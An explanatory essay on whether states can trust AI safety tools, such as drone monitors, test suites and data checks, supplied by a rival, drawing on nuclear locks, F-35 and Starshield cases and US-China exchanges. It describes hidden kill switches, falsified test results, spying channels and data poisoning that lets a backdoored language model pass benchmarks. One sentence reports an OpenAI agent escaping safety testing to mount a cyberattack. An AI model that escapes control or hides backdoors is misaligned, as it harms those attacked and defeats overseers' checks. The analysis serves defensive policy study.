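# Fear of backdoors in safety tools supplied by a rival state

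## Why a state would offer safety tools to a rival

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It blocks the signals that arm the warhead until someone enters the right code, so a thief, or an officer acting without orders, cannot use the weapon. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in the early 1960s. During the Cold War it also passed the idea to the Soviet Union.

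Suppose American officials offer such a lock to a government that distrusts them. Even if the offer is sincere, the receiving government has to ask whether the lock contains a second way to disable the weapon that only Washington knows about. The lock is built to stop a bomb from working, and its designers understand it better than anyone who will install it. After 2001, Pakistan suspected that American locks might have such a backdoor.

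The same difficulty can arise with any safety tool, meaning a device, program or test method meant to prevent accidental, unauthorised or uncontrolled behaviour of a weapon. The supplier is the state offering the tool, and the recipient is the rival that would use it. A backdoor is a deliberately hidden function that lets someone who knows of it influence or read a system.

### What the supplier gains

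A missile launched by mistake would most likely land on the supplier's territory or an ally's. The supplier's leaders would have minutes to decide whether the launch was an accident or the start of a war. An unauthorised launch is especially hard to interpret from outside, because the rival's leaders may truthfully deny ordering an attack that the supplier can see coming.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) treats the PAL as a case of a technological leader sharing something because sharing served its own interests. According to the paper, this was possible because both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. Rivals may see the same benefit in sharing software for an autonomous weapon,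 but that software can easily be too complex to explain without revealing such facts.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, extended this worry to weapons that use AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, lists several ways a conflict could escalate by accident: a system fails to perform as intended, two sides' systems interact in ways that nobody tested, or a machine or a person misreads a signal. AI also speeds up fighting, which leaves less time to de-escalate. The commission thought that Russia and China were likely to test their systems less rigorously than the United States. It based this judgement partly on a lack of information, since it also wrote that the two countries' testing procedures were secret, if they existed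 at all.

Beijing has reason for the same worry about Washington. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that orders the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. The supplier can also be Chinese. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models, used a Chinese model to contain a cyberattack by an OpenAI agent that had escaped during safety testing. According to a Reuters report carried by CTV News, the safeguards on the closed American models were too strict for the job.

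### Safety tools for military AI

The counterparts of the PAL in military AI are mostly programs, and some of them come much closer to the weapon than others.

A test suite can stay outside the rival's deployed system. The tester gives the AI model thousands of situations, and a scoring program compares its responses with the correct ones. The suite runs in a laboratory or a simulator, and only needs to send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Civilian test suites are already used across borders. Bucknall and colleagues mention a pilot exercise in which an international network of AI safety institutes used Inspect, a British testing framework, and Project Moonshot, one from Singapore. Those institutes belonged to governments on good terms, and they were not testing weapons.

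Data checks are used before a model is finished. A target-recognition system learns from labelled images and sensor recordings. A checking program searches these for wrong labels, for gaps (such as no images of snow for a system that will fly in northern winters) and for entries that an enemy has planted to make the model learn the wrong behaviour. The program has to run on the data itself, wherever the recipient keeps it. Bucknall and colleagues also discuss methods for confirming that a model came from a particular dataset, which is harder and requires access to both the dataset and the model.

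In formal verification, an engineer states a property mathematically, for instance that no input within certain limits can ever produce a certain output, and a program tries to prove that the property holds in every permitted case. Testing, by comparison, covers only the cases that somebody ran. Verification happens at the design stage, on the developer's computers, and generally requires the model's internals and a precise statement of what the weapon should do and in what conditions.

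How much can be proved depends on the system. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues called the existing methods inadequate for language models and for complex autonomous agents that interact with people. But according to a 2025 paper on nuclear command and control from CSIS, a Washington think tank, it was becoming possible for certain classes of narrower problems to prove that a system will never fail under standard operating conditions. These judgements are compatible, because it is far easier to prove something about a small network with a few numerical inputs than about a system that has to interpret a battlefield.

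A runtime monitor is software that watches a weapon while it operates, including in combat, and can warn about, block or stop an action. It runs inside the weapon or on its control link and needs live data. To do more than warn, it also needs the power to interrupt commands. NSCAI suggested something similar when it said that the United States, Russia and China might agree to build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would stop an automated escalation in specified scenarios unless a human intervened. The commission also suggested that weapons could keep records of their operation that inspectors could authenticate and spot-check. Such a recorder would need to read a lot of data but would not need the power to stop anything.

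### A monitor on an armed drone

An armed drone, for example, might have cameras and infrared sensors that feed a recognition model. The model labels an object as a missile launcher, works out its position and proposes an attack. The monitor sits between that proposal and the release of the weapon. It receives the same sensor data as the model, as well as the targeting data, which consists of the object's label, the model's confidence in that label, the object's location and the mission orders.

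The monitor then checks whether the target is inside the area that the commander authorised and whether a person has approved the attack, if the rules require it. It also checks whether the images resemble the conditions in which engineers tested the recognition model, or whether there is smoke, glare or jamming of a kind they didn't test. If any check fails, the monitor withholds the release signal and sends the operator a reason.

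If the supplier writes this monitor for a drone the recipient flies, both gain as long as the monitor works and does only what the supplier claims. The recipient wastes fewer weapons on the wrong targets, and the supplier's ships and soldiers face less risk of an attack that nobody ordered. But to work, the monitor must read nearly everything the drone has recorded about an attack and be able to prevent one.

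A PAL can also prevent an attack, but it doesn't use information about the target. It only checks whether a code is correct. The drone monitor, by contrast, has to apply thresholds that its author chose, such as how much smoke is too much.

### The proposal for a "permissive action link for AI"

The comparison with nuclear locks is some years old. Jason Matheny called for a "permissive action link for AI" when he was a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He was also the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*.

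The commission made a cautious official proposal along these lines in its 2021 chapter. It recommended that the US departments of defence and energy fund research on features that would stop unauthorised people from using an autonomous weapon or reprogramming it by changing key parameters. "If appropriate", the United States could share these methods with Russia and China to prevent the spread of such weapons or a loss of control over them. These features are fairly literal locks, closer to the original PAL than the drone monitor is.

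In an endnote to the recommendation, the commission cited the sharing of PALs with the Soviet Union but was not sure that AI had any equivalent, a technology that would reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation without also greatly improving the weapon's military performance. This is a serious objection, because a monitor that keeps a drone from firing at the wrong things also makes it a better drone, while a lock on a bomb does not make the bomb more powerful. The commission concluded that the United States would have to consider cooperation case by case.

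### Official talks between the United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China have talked about AI on and off since May 2024, when they held a dialogue in Geneva. That November, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, their leaders agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. A summit in Beijing in May 2026 led to a new round of talks. Over the summer, analysts told Reuters that these talks might collapse after American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its model on the output of an American one and threatened sanctions.

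According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held a first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. Two days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

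In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they make sure people stay in charge of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

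Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding on human control would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

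None of these public accounts mentions either side giving the other safety software, for weapons or anything else. The planned exchange on testing methods comes closest, but Bessent was talking about tests that a developer runs before releasing a model, not software inside a drone. Economic officials running a trade consultation are also unlikely to decide what code goes into a weapon.

### Why the supplier may hesitate

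These talks resemble what cautious American analysts had recommended. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a 2025 commentary from the American research organisation RAND, accepts that the United States may want to keep a competitor safer out of self-interest. But it advises Washington to prefer subjects such as risk management and incident reporting to technical matters.

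One reason for a state to hesitate is that safety know-how can also improve a rival's capabilities. RAND gives the example of a test that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, which could also help train a model to carry them out. The same is probably true of weapons, since hard cases that are good for testing target recognition are also good for teaching it. RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress becomes much faster, in response to the objection that China's skilled researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway.

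The other reason to withhold safety tools is that they may encourage a rival to take more risks. A military that trusts its AI more will use it in more dangerous places, and a system that is somewhat safer but still unreliable could set off a crisis there. American officials once held back PALs from Pakistan partly because they feared that surer control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. For military AI, this looks like the more lasting of RAND's objections, because a commander's overreliance on a monitor is dangerous no matter who invented it. Leaked know-how harms the supplier only while it has a lead.

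Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could cooperate on shared protocols and on research into verifying claims about AI systems, but they expect more trouble from shared infrastructure and evaluations. One risk they list is that a partner might use the cooperation to plant a backdoor.

### The recipient's side of the offer

All of this assumes that the recipient would accept the tools. NSCAI gave a reason to doubt that when it rejected a treaty ban on autonomous weapons. It did so partly because checking compliance would require foreign inspectors to see the weapons' code, and states would refuse because that would put the security of their systems at risk. A foreign monitor on a drone would not necessarily reveal the drone's code to the state that wrote the monitor, but it would put that state's code inside the weapon, which would probably be little more acceptable to the recipient.

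American arguments for cooperation do not always help, because officials in Beijing can read them too and may become more suspicious. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (July 2026) reported that former US officials favored safety talks with China partly because the talks offer Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

Evidence that the supplier sincerely fears accidents would not rule out a backdoor, because a state can fear its rival's accidents and still plan to defeat that rival. The supplier wants a monitor that stops the recipient's drone from firing when its sensors are unreliable. In a war, the supplier would want the drone not to fire at all, and the same monitor could do that too.

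## Three fears: disabled weapons, false test results and spying

Officials who suspect a backdoor in a foreign tool may fear that it could disable their weapons in a war, pass a faulty weapon as safe, or send secrets abroad. People often raise these fears together, as Chinese regulators did in 2025 when they questioned Nvidia about both remote shutdown and location tracking in its chips. But a supplier would have to do something quite different in each case, and a precaution against one can be useless against another.

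### Stopping the weapon

A kill switch is a function, hidden or declared, that lets an outside party stop a system from working. The drone monitor already has the hardest part of one, since it can hold back the release signal. A supplier who wanted a hidden switch would have to add a trigger, meaning an event that turns the function on, and a way for the trigger to reach the drone. The drone would not have to send anything back, but without a reply the supplier would go to war not knowing whether the switch had worked.

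The supplier would probably save the switch for the first hours of a major war. Using it in a border skirmish would protect only a few targets, and the recipient might then remove the monitor from all its drones. Until the major war, the monitor would work as advertised. Then it would keep the drones from firing and report glare or jamming to their operators as the cause. A more selective switch might block attacks only on the supplier's own ships, so the recipient could use its drones against everyone else for years without noticing anything wrong.

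### Passing a faulty weapon

False assurance occurs when a tool reports that a system is safe because the tool's maker has arranged for it to miss a fault. The supplier must know of a fault and have a place in the recipient's testing process, but it needs no channel into the weapon. Suppose the drone's recognition model fails to detect vehicles under a certain kind of camouflage netting. The supplier could leave pictures of that netting out of its test suite, or design the monitor not to flag them as unlike anything in the tests.

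The deception happens in peacetime, and the supplier's army benefits years later when it buys the netting. The recipient would notice only that a weapon that tested well did badly in combat, which also happens to armies whose tools have not been tampered with. The supplier would have to choose a fault that made the drone miss, because one that made it attack the wrong things would bring back the accidents that the tool was meant to prevent.

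*China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that research by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute found that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can plant a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters. The model behaves normally until it meets a very specific input, so it can pass leading safety benchmarks. An honest tester who doesn't know the trigger can therefore miss the backdoor, and a dishonest tester who knows it would only have to leave it out of the test. The article is about language models that anyone can download, and the number of documents may not carry over to a model that recognises missile launchers, but a test of either kind of model can miss a rare input.

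Bucknall and colleagues describe a related trick, which they call a verification backdoor. Two rivals jointly build a mechanism for checking whether each is keeping an agreement, and one plants a weakness that lets it feign compliance. The false report is about the cheater's own AI, whereas a dishonest test suite gives the recipient false results about its own weapon.

### Spying through the tool

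To spy on the recipient, the supplier needs a tool that can read valuable data and a channel for sending it out. The tool doesn't need any control over the weapon, and it may not need a trigger, since it can copy data continuously. Even a short summary of what the drone monitor reads would reveal where the recipient's drones operate and what they can recognise.

Spying is most useful if it starts early and never stops. A supplier that uses the monitor to spy therefore has a reason not to use it as a kill switch, because disabling a weapon could raise suspicion and lead the recipient to discover both functions. The recipient might notice nothing of the spying itself, or it might notice unexplained data traffic or an enemy that always seems to have moved its launchers the day before a strike.

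Software that depends on the supplier's computers makes spying much easier. Fedasiuk separates Chinese models that users run on their own machines from those they reach over the internet, where each request to DeepSeek's V3 model can carry up to 100,000 words to a server in China. A military would hardly accept a monitor that asked a rival's server for permission to fire. (Even a tool with no hidden channel can reveal a good deal about a weapon, but that is a separate problem.)

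### Bugs and declared controls

A bug and a backdoor can have identical code, since they differ in what the programmer intended. Suppose the monitor blocks every shot when the sun is low over water. Its engineers may have had too few pictures of sunsets at sea, or the supplier may have added the flaw deliberately because its navy plans to attack at dawn.

Whether the supplier planted a flaw may matter less to the recipient than whether the supplier knows about it. If the supplier finds an accidental bug in its monitor after delivery and keeps quiet, it gains much the same power as if it had planted the bug. The recipient could establish that every programmer acted in good faith and still have a weapon that its rival knows how to stop.

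A supplier can also control a product through means the buyer knows about. Ukraine's drones rely on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. Overnight into 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals began to lose their connection at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit, according to *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026). One Ukrainian corps lost the link for 10 to 20 seconds at a time and cancelled some missions. Three days later, interceptor drones still lost the link above 161 km/h, while the Russian jet-powered drones they chase fly at about 400 km/h.

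Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that the US government owns and controls Starshield and sets any limits on its speed or use. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine had come from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request.

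If the officials' account is right, Washington hampered Ukrainian drones in the middle of a war just by changing a service that Ukraine knew to be American. It needed no hidden code in the drones. Ukraine's forces knew this control existed, but its use surprised them because nobody had warned them.

### The alleged F-35 kill switch

Twenty countries have joined the programme for the F-35, an American stealth fighter. In March 2025, after the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, newspapers in several European countries asked whether Washington could also switch off its allies' jets. *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*, on the website of the jet's maker, Lockheed Martin, traces the idea to an unsubstantiated rumour on social media. The American defence news site TWZ noted in *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* that such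 claims had circulated before.

Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that a remote shutdown was possible. The Swiss defence ministry went further and said that nobody could block the jet by interfering with its electronics, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. Lockheed pointed journalists to these two statements. On 18 March the Pentagon office in charge of the programme said, "There is no kill switch."

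TWZ found no evidence of a switch either, and nothing published since seems to have changed that. Even so, the Swiss assurance is stronger than a customer can easily justify. China Military Online's *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* (2026) points out that the core source code and the mission systems remain under American control. The Chinese military press has a motive to stir up trouble between the allies, but it largely agrees with TWZ about American control of the jet's support and data.

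TWZ mainly argued that Washington doesn't need a switch to disable F-35s, because the jets need a constant supply of parts. Many of their electronic units are sealed and must go back to designated facilities for repair. Customers can't do this work at home because nobody there knows how. Even American jets suffer from shortages. Scanlon (2026), in *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*, reported that the share of the fleet able to carry out all its missions fell to 25% in fiscal 2025, though nobody was trying to ground the aircraft.

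The jet also needs mission data files, which a computer network loads before a flight. They describe enemy air defences and help plot a route that radar is least likely to detect. Most foreign customers depend on facilities in the United States for this work, and American policy forbids them to test the data independently outside the country. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and received a final refusal in 2009, according to the analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ. A jet without up-to-date files could still take off, but an enemy would be more likely to see it and shoot it down.

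In 2019, after Turkey bought Russian air-defence missiles, the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme and blocked delivery of jets that Turkey had already paid for. Israel has more independence than any other foreign operator. It negotiated the right to fly outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, but it still has to get spare parts from abroad.

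Dependence of this kind takes weeks or months to have an effect, and the victim knows what is happening. That makes it a poor substitute for a kill switch in the first hours of a war, but a good means of pressure on an ally. It also worried governments that had no proof of anything hidden. Portugal's defence minister said on 13 March 2025 that the United States might limit the use of its aircraft or the supply of components, and Canada said three days later that it was looking at alternatives to the F-35. European air forces have still continued to take delivery of F-35s.

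A drone monitor would give its supplier less of this slow kind of power. Software doesn't wear out the way a stealth coating does. The recipient could also fly the drone without the monitor, unless the drone was built to stay disarmed without one. The monitor would need updates as sensors and jamming methods changed. If the supplier withheld them, the monitor would gradually become too cautious or not cautious enough, and the recipient would have time to write a replacement.

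But hidden control matters more to a rival than to an ally. Justin Bronk of the British think tank RUSI said during the F-35 debate that a country relying on the United States for its targeting, satellite communications and munitions had bigger problems than its mission data files. A rival usually makes those things itself, so the American monitor might be the only foreign part in its drone.

### Are safety tools good hiding places?

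A recipient might think a foreign safety tool more dangerous than other foreign equipment. Its reasoning could go like this:

1. A safety tool has privileged access. It can read the weapon's data and interrupt its commands.
2. Stopping the weapon is the tool's proper job, so code that stops the weapon does not look out of place.
3. A malicious stop looks like caution, so the victim will take it for an honest one.
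4. A supplier that wants a backdoor in a rival's weapon should therefore hide it in a safety tool.

The claim about access is true of the drone monitor, but other parts of the drone have as much access or more. The flight computer could crash the aircraft, which the monitor can't do. A better reason to single out safety tools is that a rival can respectably offer a monitor, whereas no military would willingly take a flight computer from its main rival. Access also varies between tools. A monitor that can only warn the operator can't stop anything itself, but it could still spy, and an operator who trusted it might hold fire on a false warning.

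A test suite that runs only in a laboratory is not on the drone when it fires, so it can't act as a kill switch unless it can change the model it tests. If the recipient lets the program write to the machine that holds the only copy of the model, the program could alter that copy, and the recipient would then install the altered model. Testing a separate copy on a separate machine, and wiping that machine afterwards, would prevent this and most of the spying. These precautions would not prevent false assurance, because the tool's report has to leave the laboratory for the tool to be useful.

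A program that checks training data is harder to contain, because it can affect a weapon without ever being connected to it. It might falsely label good pictures of the supplier's new armoured vehicle as blurred and recommend deleting them. If the recipient followed the advice, it would train a model that was bad at recognising the vehicle.

The claim about the tool's proper job is the strongest part of the argument. An inspector who found a connection between a drone's battery and its release signal would want to know why it was there. But the inspector would expect that connection in a monitor, so a dishonest supplier would only have to change the conditions under which the monitor uses it, perhaps by shifting a threshold. Bucknall and colleagues expect the difficulty of hiding a backdoor to vary greatly between mechanisms, and this is one reason it might.

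But the recipient also knows that a monitor can stop the drone, so it will inspect the monitor first and may insist on an override. The argument also doesn't apply to spying, because a monitor has no obvious need to transmit pictures to anyone but the operator, and a hidden transmitter would look as odd there as in a battery. It applies better to false test results, because a test suite is supposed to report when a system has passed.

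The recipient would be more likely to mistake a malicious stop for caution if few drones stopped and there was little time to compare them. A single stop in smoke would not suggest sabotage, but five hundred on the first morning of a war strongly would, and the recipient could check the recorded pictures for smoke. A supplier could make its interference harder to spot by blocking only some shots, but then more attacks would get through.

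The Starshield case gives some idea of how long the confusion might last. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Ukraine sent connected vehicles elsewhere in Europe for speed tests, and they worked normally there. By 17 October President Zelensky was calling the limits planned. Service later returned to normal, but in mid-November UNN's *Ukraine again records Starshield speed restrictions* reported new limits along the front line and in occupied territory, a pattern that a fault in the terminals would be unlikely to produce.

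Within days Ukraine had good evidence that somebody had set the limits on purpose, but an official account of who did it was harder to get. ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reported that the inspector general declined to investigate in late October and told lawmakers that this was a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force.

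A corrupted monitor would probably be harder to expose than a slowed satellite link. Even an uncorrupted monitor should block more shots at the front, because of the smoke and jamming there, so comparing block rates between places would prove less. The recipient might still work it out from the pictures in a few days. By then the monitor would have blocked valid shots during the first hours of the war, which was probably all the supplier wanted.

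### Can isolation keep a trigger out?

An obvious precaution is to cut the weapon off from outside networks. This works well against a trigger sent by radio, which suits a supplier because it can stop many drones at once, at a time the supplier chooses. A drone with no receiver can't pick up the command. If the drone has a receiver, encryption and signal filtering help, provided that the supplier didn't also write the filtering software.

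Isolation doesn't help against a trigger carried in sensor input. A drone has to use its cameras, and the supplier could design the monitor to react to something they pick up. Such a trigger works only on drones that come close enough to detect it, so it could protect a ship or a column of vehicles but couldn't ground a whole fleet at its bases.

A backdoor triggered by a date needs a clock but no message. However, the supplier would have to pick the date in advance, and few governments know years ahead when they will be at war. The supplier could instead make the monitor stop working unless it received a regular renewal, but the recipient would probably notice this in peacetime, the first time a renewal came late.

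An update can add a hidden function that was not in the version the recipient originally inspected, and a technician can carry the update to an isolated drone on a memory stick. The recipient can delay or refuse an update, but is then left with an older and less reliable monitor. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. It showed the operators normal readings while it damaged the machines.

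Isolation slows spying but doesn't always stop it. A monitor can store data until someone collects it, for instance when a unit goes back to its maker for repair, as the F-35's sealed electronics do. Isolation doesn't protect against false assurance, because the recipient's engineers read the misleading report on their own screens, and the drone would still have the fault even if it never had a radio.

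Removing the drone's communications link to keep a rival out can also make the drone less safe. Without the link, an operator on the ground can't approve an attack as it unfolds, so the military has to rely on approval given before take-off, when nobody has yet seen the target.

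## What an honest tool reveals about a weapon

In 1992 engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began designing a container for Russian pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads. Russia needed to store the pits safely as it took old weapons apart. In Hecker's *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, Jerry Freedman, who worked on the project, recalls that the pits' size and the heat they gave off were delicate issues. Both are clues to how Russia builds its warheads. The Americans needed at least rough figures for them before they could build the container, so searching the finished container for hidden transmitters would not have kept that information from them.

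Exposure is what a recipient reveals about its weapons by using a tool or accepting help with it, even if the tool is honest. The same problem came up after 2001, when American officials asked Pakistan for details of its warheads. With the drone, exposure depends on what the recipient lets the supplier see.

### Test results

A supplier could ask for as little as the result of its own test suite. If the recipient runs 1,000 pictures through the drone's recognition model and reports only a pass or a fail, it sends back one bit. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about ten bits. A right-or-wrong mark for every picture can carry 1,000 bits.

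Even a few bits of test results can be valuable to the supplier, because it chose the pictures. If it learns that the model gets 97% of them right in clear daylight and 58% in fog, it knows one of the drone's operating limits and what weather to move its launchers in. Reporting only a pass or fail is safer, unless the supplier can repeat the test. It could then send a second version of the suite with a hundred extra pictures of its newest launcher and see whether the pass turns into a fail.

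If the recipient also sends the model's answer and confidence for each picture, the supplier can train its own model to give similar answers. It can then look for paint patterns that fool the copy, and some of these will probably fool the original too.

### Logs and test scenarios

If the monitor blocks too many shots and the recipient asks the supplier's engineers to find out why, the engineers will want logs as well as scores. A log entry might give the drone's position, the object's label, the edge of the authorised area, the time a person approved the attack and the reason for the block.

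A rival could use a few hundred such entries to work out much of the recipient's rules of engagement, the orders governing when its forces may fire. If the drone never fires within 300 metres of a hospital, the rival can park its launchers inside that radius. If an approval expires after ten minutes, the rival knows how long it must jam the link for the approval to lapse.

Test scenarios can be just as revealing, because the recipient writes them to match the missions it expects to fly. If it asks for help with snow-covered mountain passes and a particular type of radar, the supplier may be able to infer which neighbour it has in mind before anyone runs a test.

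### Source code and model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The supplier could test the model in private as often as it liked. It could also calculate how a small change to each part of a picture would alter the model's confidence, and adjust the picture step by step until the model no longer recognised the launcher. Fooling the model is harder with real paint in real weather than on a screen, but the supplier could try thousands of designs before painting a vehicle.

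The drone's source code would show how it navigates and what it does when it loses contact with its operator. Formal verification also requires a precise statement of the property to be proved, which could be just as revealing, since it may be the rules of engagement in mathematical form.

The drone's weights show what it can recognise, but its logs can show when its commander will let it fire. A recipient that guarded the weights and shared the logs freely could therefore give away the more useful secret, even though logs offer less technical access.

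### Why a list of failures is dangerous

A safety engineer looks for the conditions in which a drone fails so that the army can fix the fault or avoid flying in those conditions. An enemy with the same findings could create those conditions deliberately. For example, if a report shows that the drone misses vehicles under wet camouflage netting, the enemy can cover its vehicles with wet netting.

Conditions on the list matter more if an enemy can create them. An enemy can't make it snow, but it can light smoke pots, hang netting and build decoys. The recipient could fix a fault before telling anyone about it, which works fairly well if the model just needs more training pictures, but badly if the fault lies in a camera that the drones will carry for another ten years.

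Even if the monitor has no flaw or hidden function, a supplier that wrote its thresholds knows roughly which conditions will make the monitor block a shot, such as how much smoke will make the drones hold fire. The recipient would be wise to change the thresholds and keep the new values secret, but the supplier could then no longer vouch for how the monitor performs.

### How exposure varies with the kind of cooperation

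Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of AI safety cooperation by how much sensitive information each might expose. They give the lowest rating, "minimal", to protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices. Rivals would mostly write down what both already know, and could leave out anything that touches national security.

The paper rates verification, by which it means any technical check on a claim about an AI system, as "minimal/moderate". An inspector who enters a data centre to confirm its computing power may also see its security systems. Developing checks built into chips may require deep knowledge of existing hardware, though some proposed methods work without the chip's specifications.

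The paper rates both shared infrastructure and evaluations "moderate". Rivals that build on their existing national infrastructure may have to explain how it works, although the paper says general testing frameworks such as Inspect are likely to avoid this. Evaluations vary by subject. Testing a model's skill at cyberattacks takes specialist knowledge that neither side wants to share, but testing whether it produces false or biased content does not.

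These ratings are the researchers' judgements about AI safety research in general, and several look too low for weapons. Formal verification, for example, would deserve a much higher rating than "minimal/moderate" if it required a rival to see the weights. The paper's usual remedy is to choose a less sensitive subject, but a military would consider almost every part of a drone's targeting system sensitive.

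The rating for protocols also needs care. Bucknall and colleagues include standards for reporting AI incidents in this category, one of the subjects that RAND prefers. Agreeing on a blank form reveals very little, but a truthful report about a drone that attacked the wrong vehicle describes a failure that an enemy might be able to reproduce.

### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

China's nuclear weapons specialists asked for American locks for their weapons in the early 1980s. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's Lop Nur test site in 1982 and took the request back to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.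 The request itself revealed a little about China's weapons, since a country that asks for locks probably has no good ones.

Agnew also brought home pieces of rock from the test site for Los Alamos to analyse. In June 1990 five more Americans went to Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. Two of them, a married couple, were nuclear weapons scientists at Los Alamos. The other three had weapons credentials but worked with foreign intelligence analysis, and Hecker, who ran Los Alamos at the time, writes that the Chinese knew this. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang has also said that China knew there were intelligence officers among the visitors. (American intelligence made use of UN inspections in Iraq in the same decade.)

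Pan, writing in the *Foreign Service Journal* in 2026, says the visitors learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. They did not need to plant a device in the tunnels to learn this. The geology matters because the same explosion shakes hard rock more than loose, dry ground, so an analyst who knows the rock can better estimate a bomb's yield from a distant seismometer's readings.

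In February 1994 Chinese weapons scientists and officials toured Los Alamos and two other American weapons laboratories. They asked to see the Nevada test site in return for the 1990 visit, but the Department of Energy refused. By the end of May, Hecker and his colleagues had concluded from their contacts that Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety. A one-point-safe warhead produces no significant nuclear yield if its conventional explosive accidentally detonates at any single point. China also apparently did not yet use explosives that are hard to set off by accident, and relied on strict handling instead. Hecker saw these findings as reasons to help, but they would also interest anyone who wanted to cause an accident.

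Hecker returned to China that October with four colleagues. He writes that the discussions gave them far more insight into the Chinese weapons establishment than the United States had been given before. But his hosts' organisation tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur that same week, and he only found out later.

The Chinese were particularly interested in collaborating on safety features built into weapons. The State Department had approved a formal exchange programme in July, but it limited the early work to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. Much of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a system for protecting and tracking nuclear material. The programme did not cover locks or any other warhead technology.

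It collapsed in 1999 after the Cox Report, written by a US House committee, concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons. An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to consider the value of scientific contacts for nuclear safety. American agencies and Congress discouraged such contacts anyway, and Beijing cut off contact with the laboratories.

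From 2004 Hecker tried to revive the exchanges. A Chinese general wanted a letter from Washington stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The American official handling the matter could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Work continued with China's civilian nuclear institutes, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security too, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit. NTI helped bring experts from both countries together near Beijing in July 2026.

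Hecker led much of this work and has reason to defend it, but Pan also describes American visitors learning a great deal. China knowingly allowed this, which suggests that exposure does not always deter a recipient. But China chose which sites to open, and the visitors went home after a few days. A recipient would find it much harder to accept a drone monitor that sent its logs to the supplier every month.

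### What the supplier reveals

A tool also exposes its supplier, because it shows how the supplier tests its own weapons. If a tenth of the pictures in an American test suite show vehicles half hidden by dust, American drones have probably had trouble with dust. Officials in Washington feared that giving China a PAL would teach Chinese engineers how to defeat the locks on American weapons.

The supplier could remove such clues and export a plainer version. The recipient would then get a weaker tool and might reasonably wonder what else the supplier had left out.

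A supplier can also reveal more general things, such as how it organises research and trains people. Hecker thinks the Chinese scientists who visited American laboratories cared more about these than about particular weapons secrets. China later rebuilt its main weapons laboratory along American lines, though the exchanges had ended by then. The United States had described much of its approach in open publications, so cutting off contact probably protected less than Congress hoped. It also ended one of the few ways Americans had of learning about China's programme.

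### Running the tool in private

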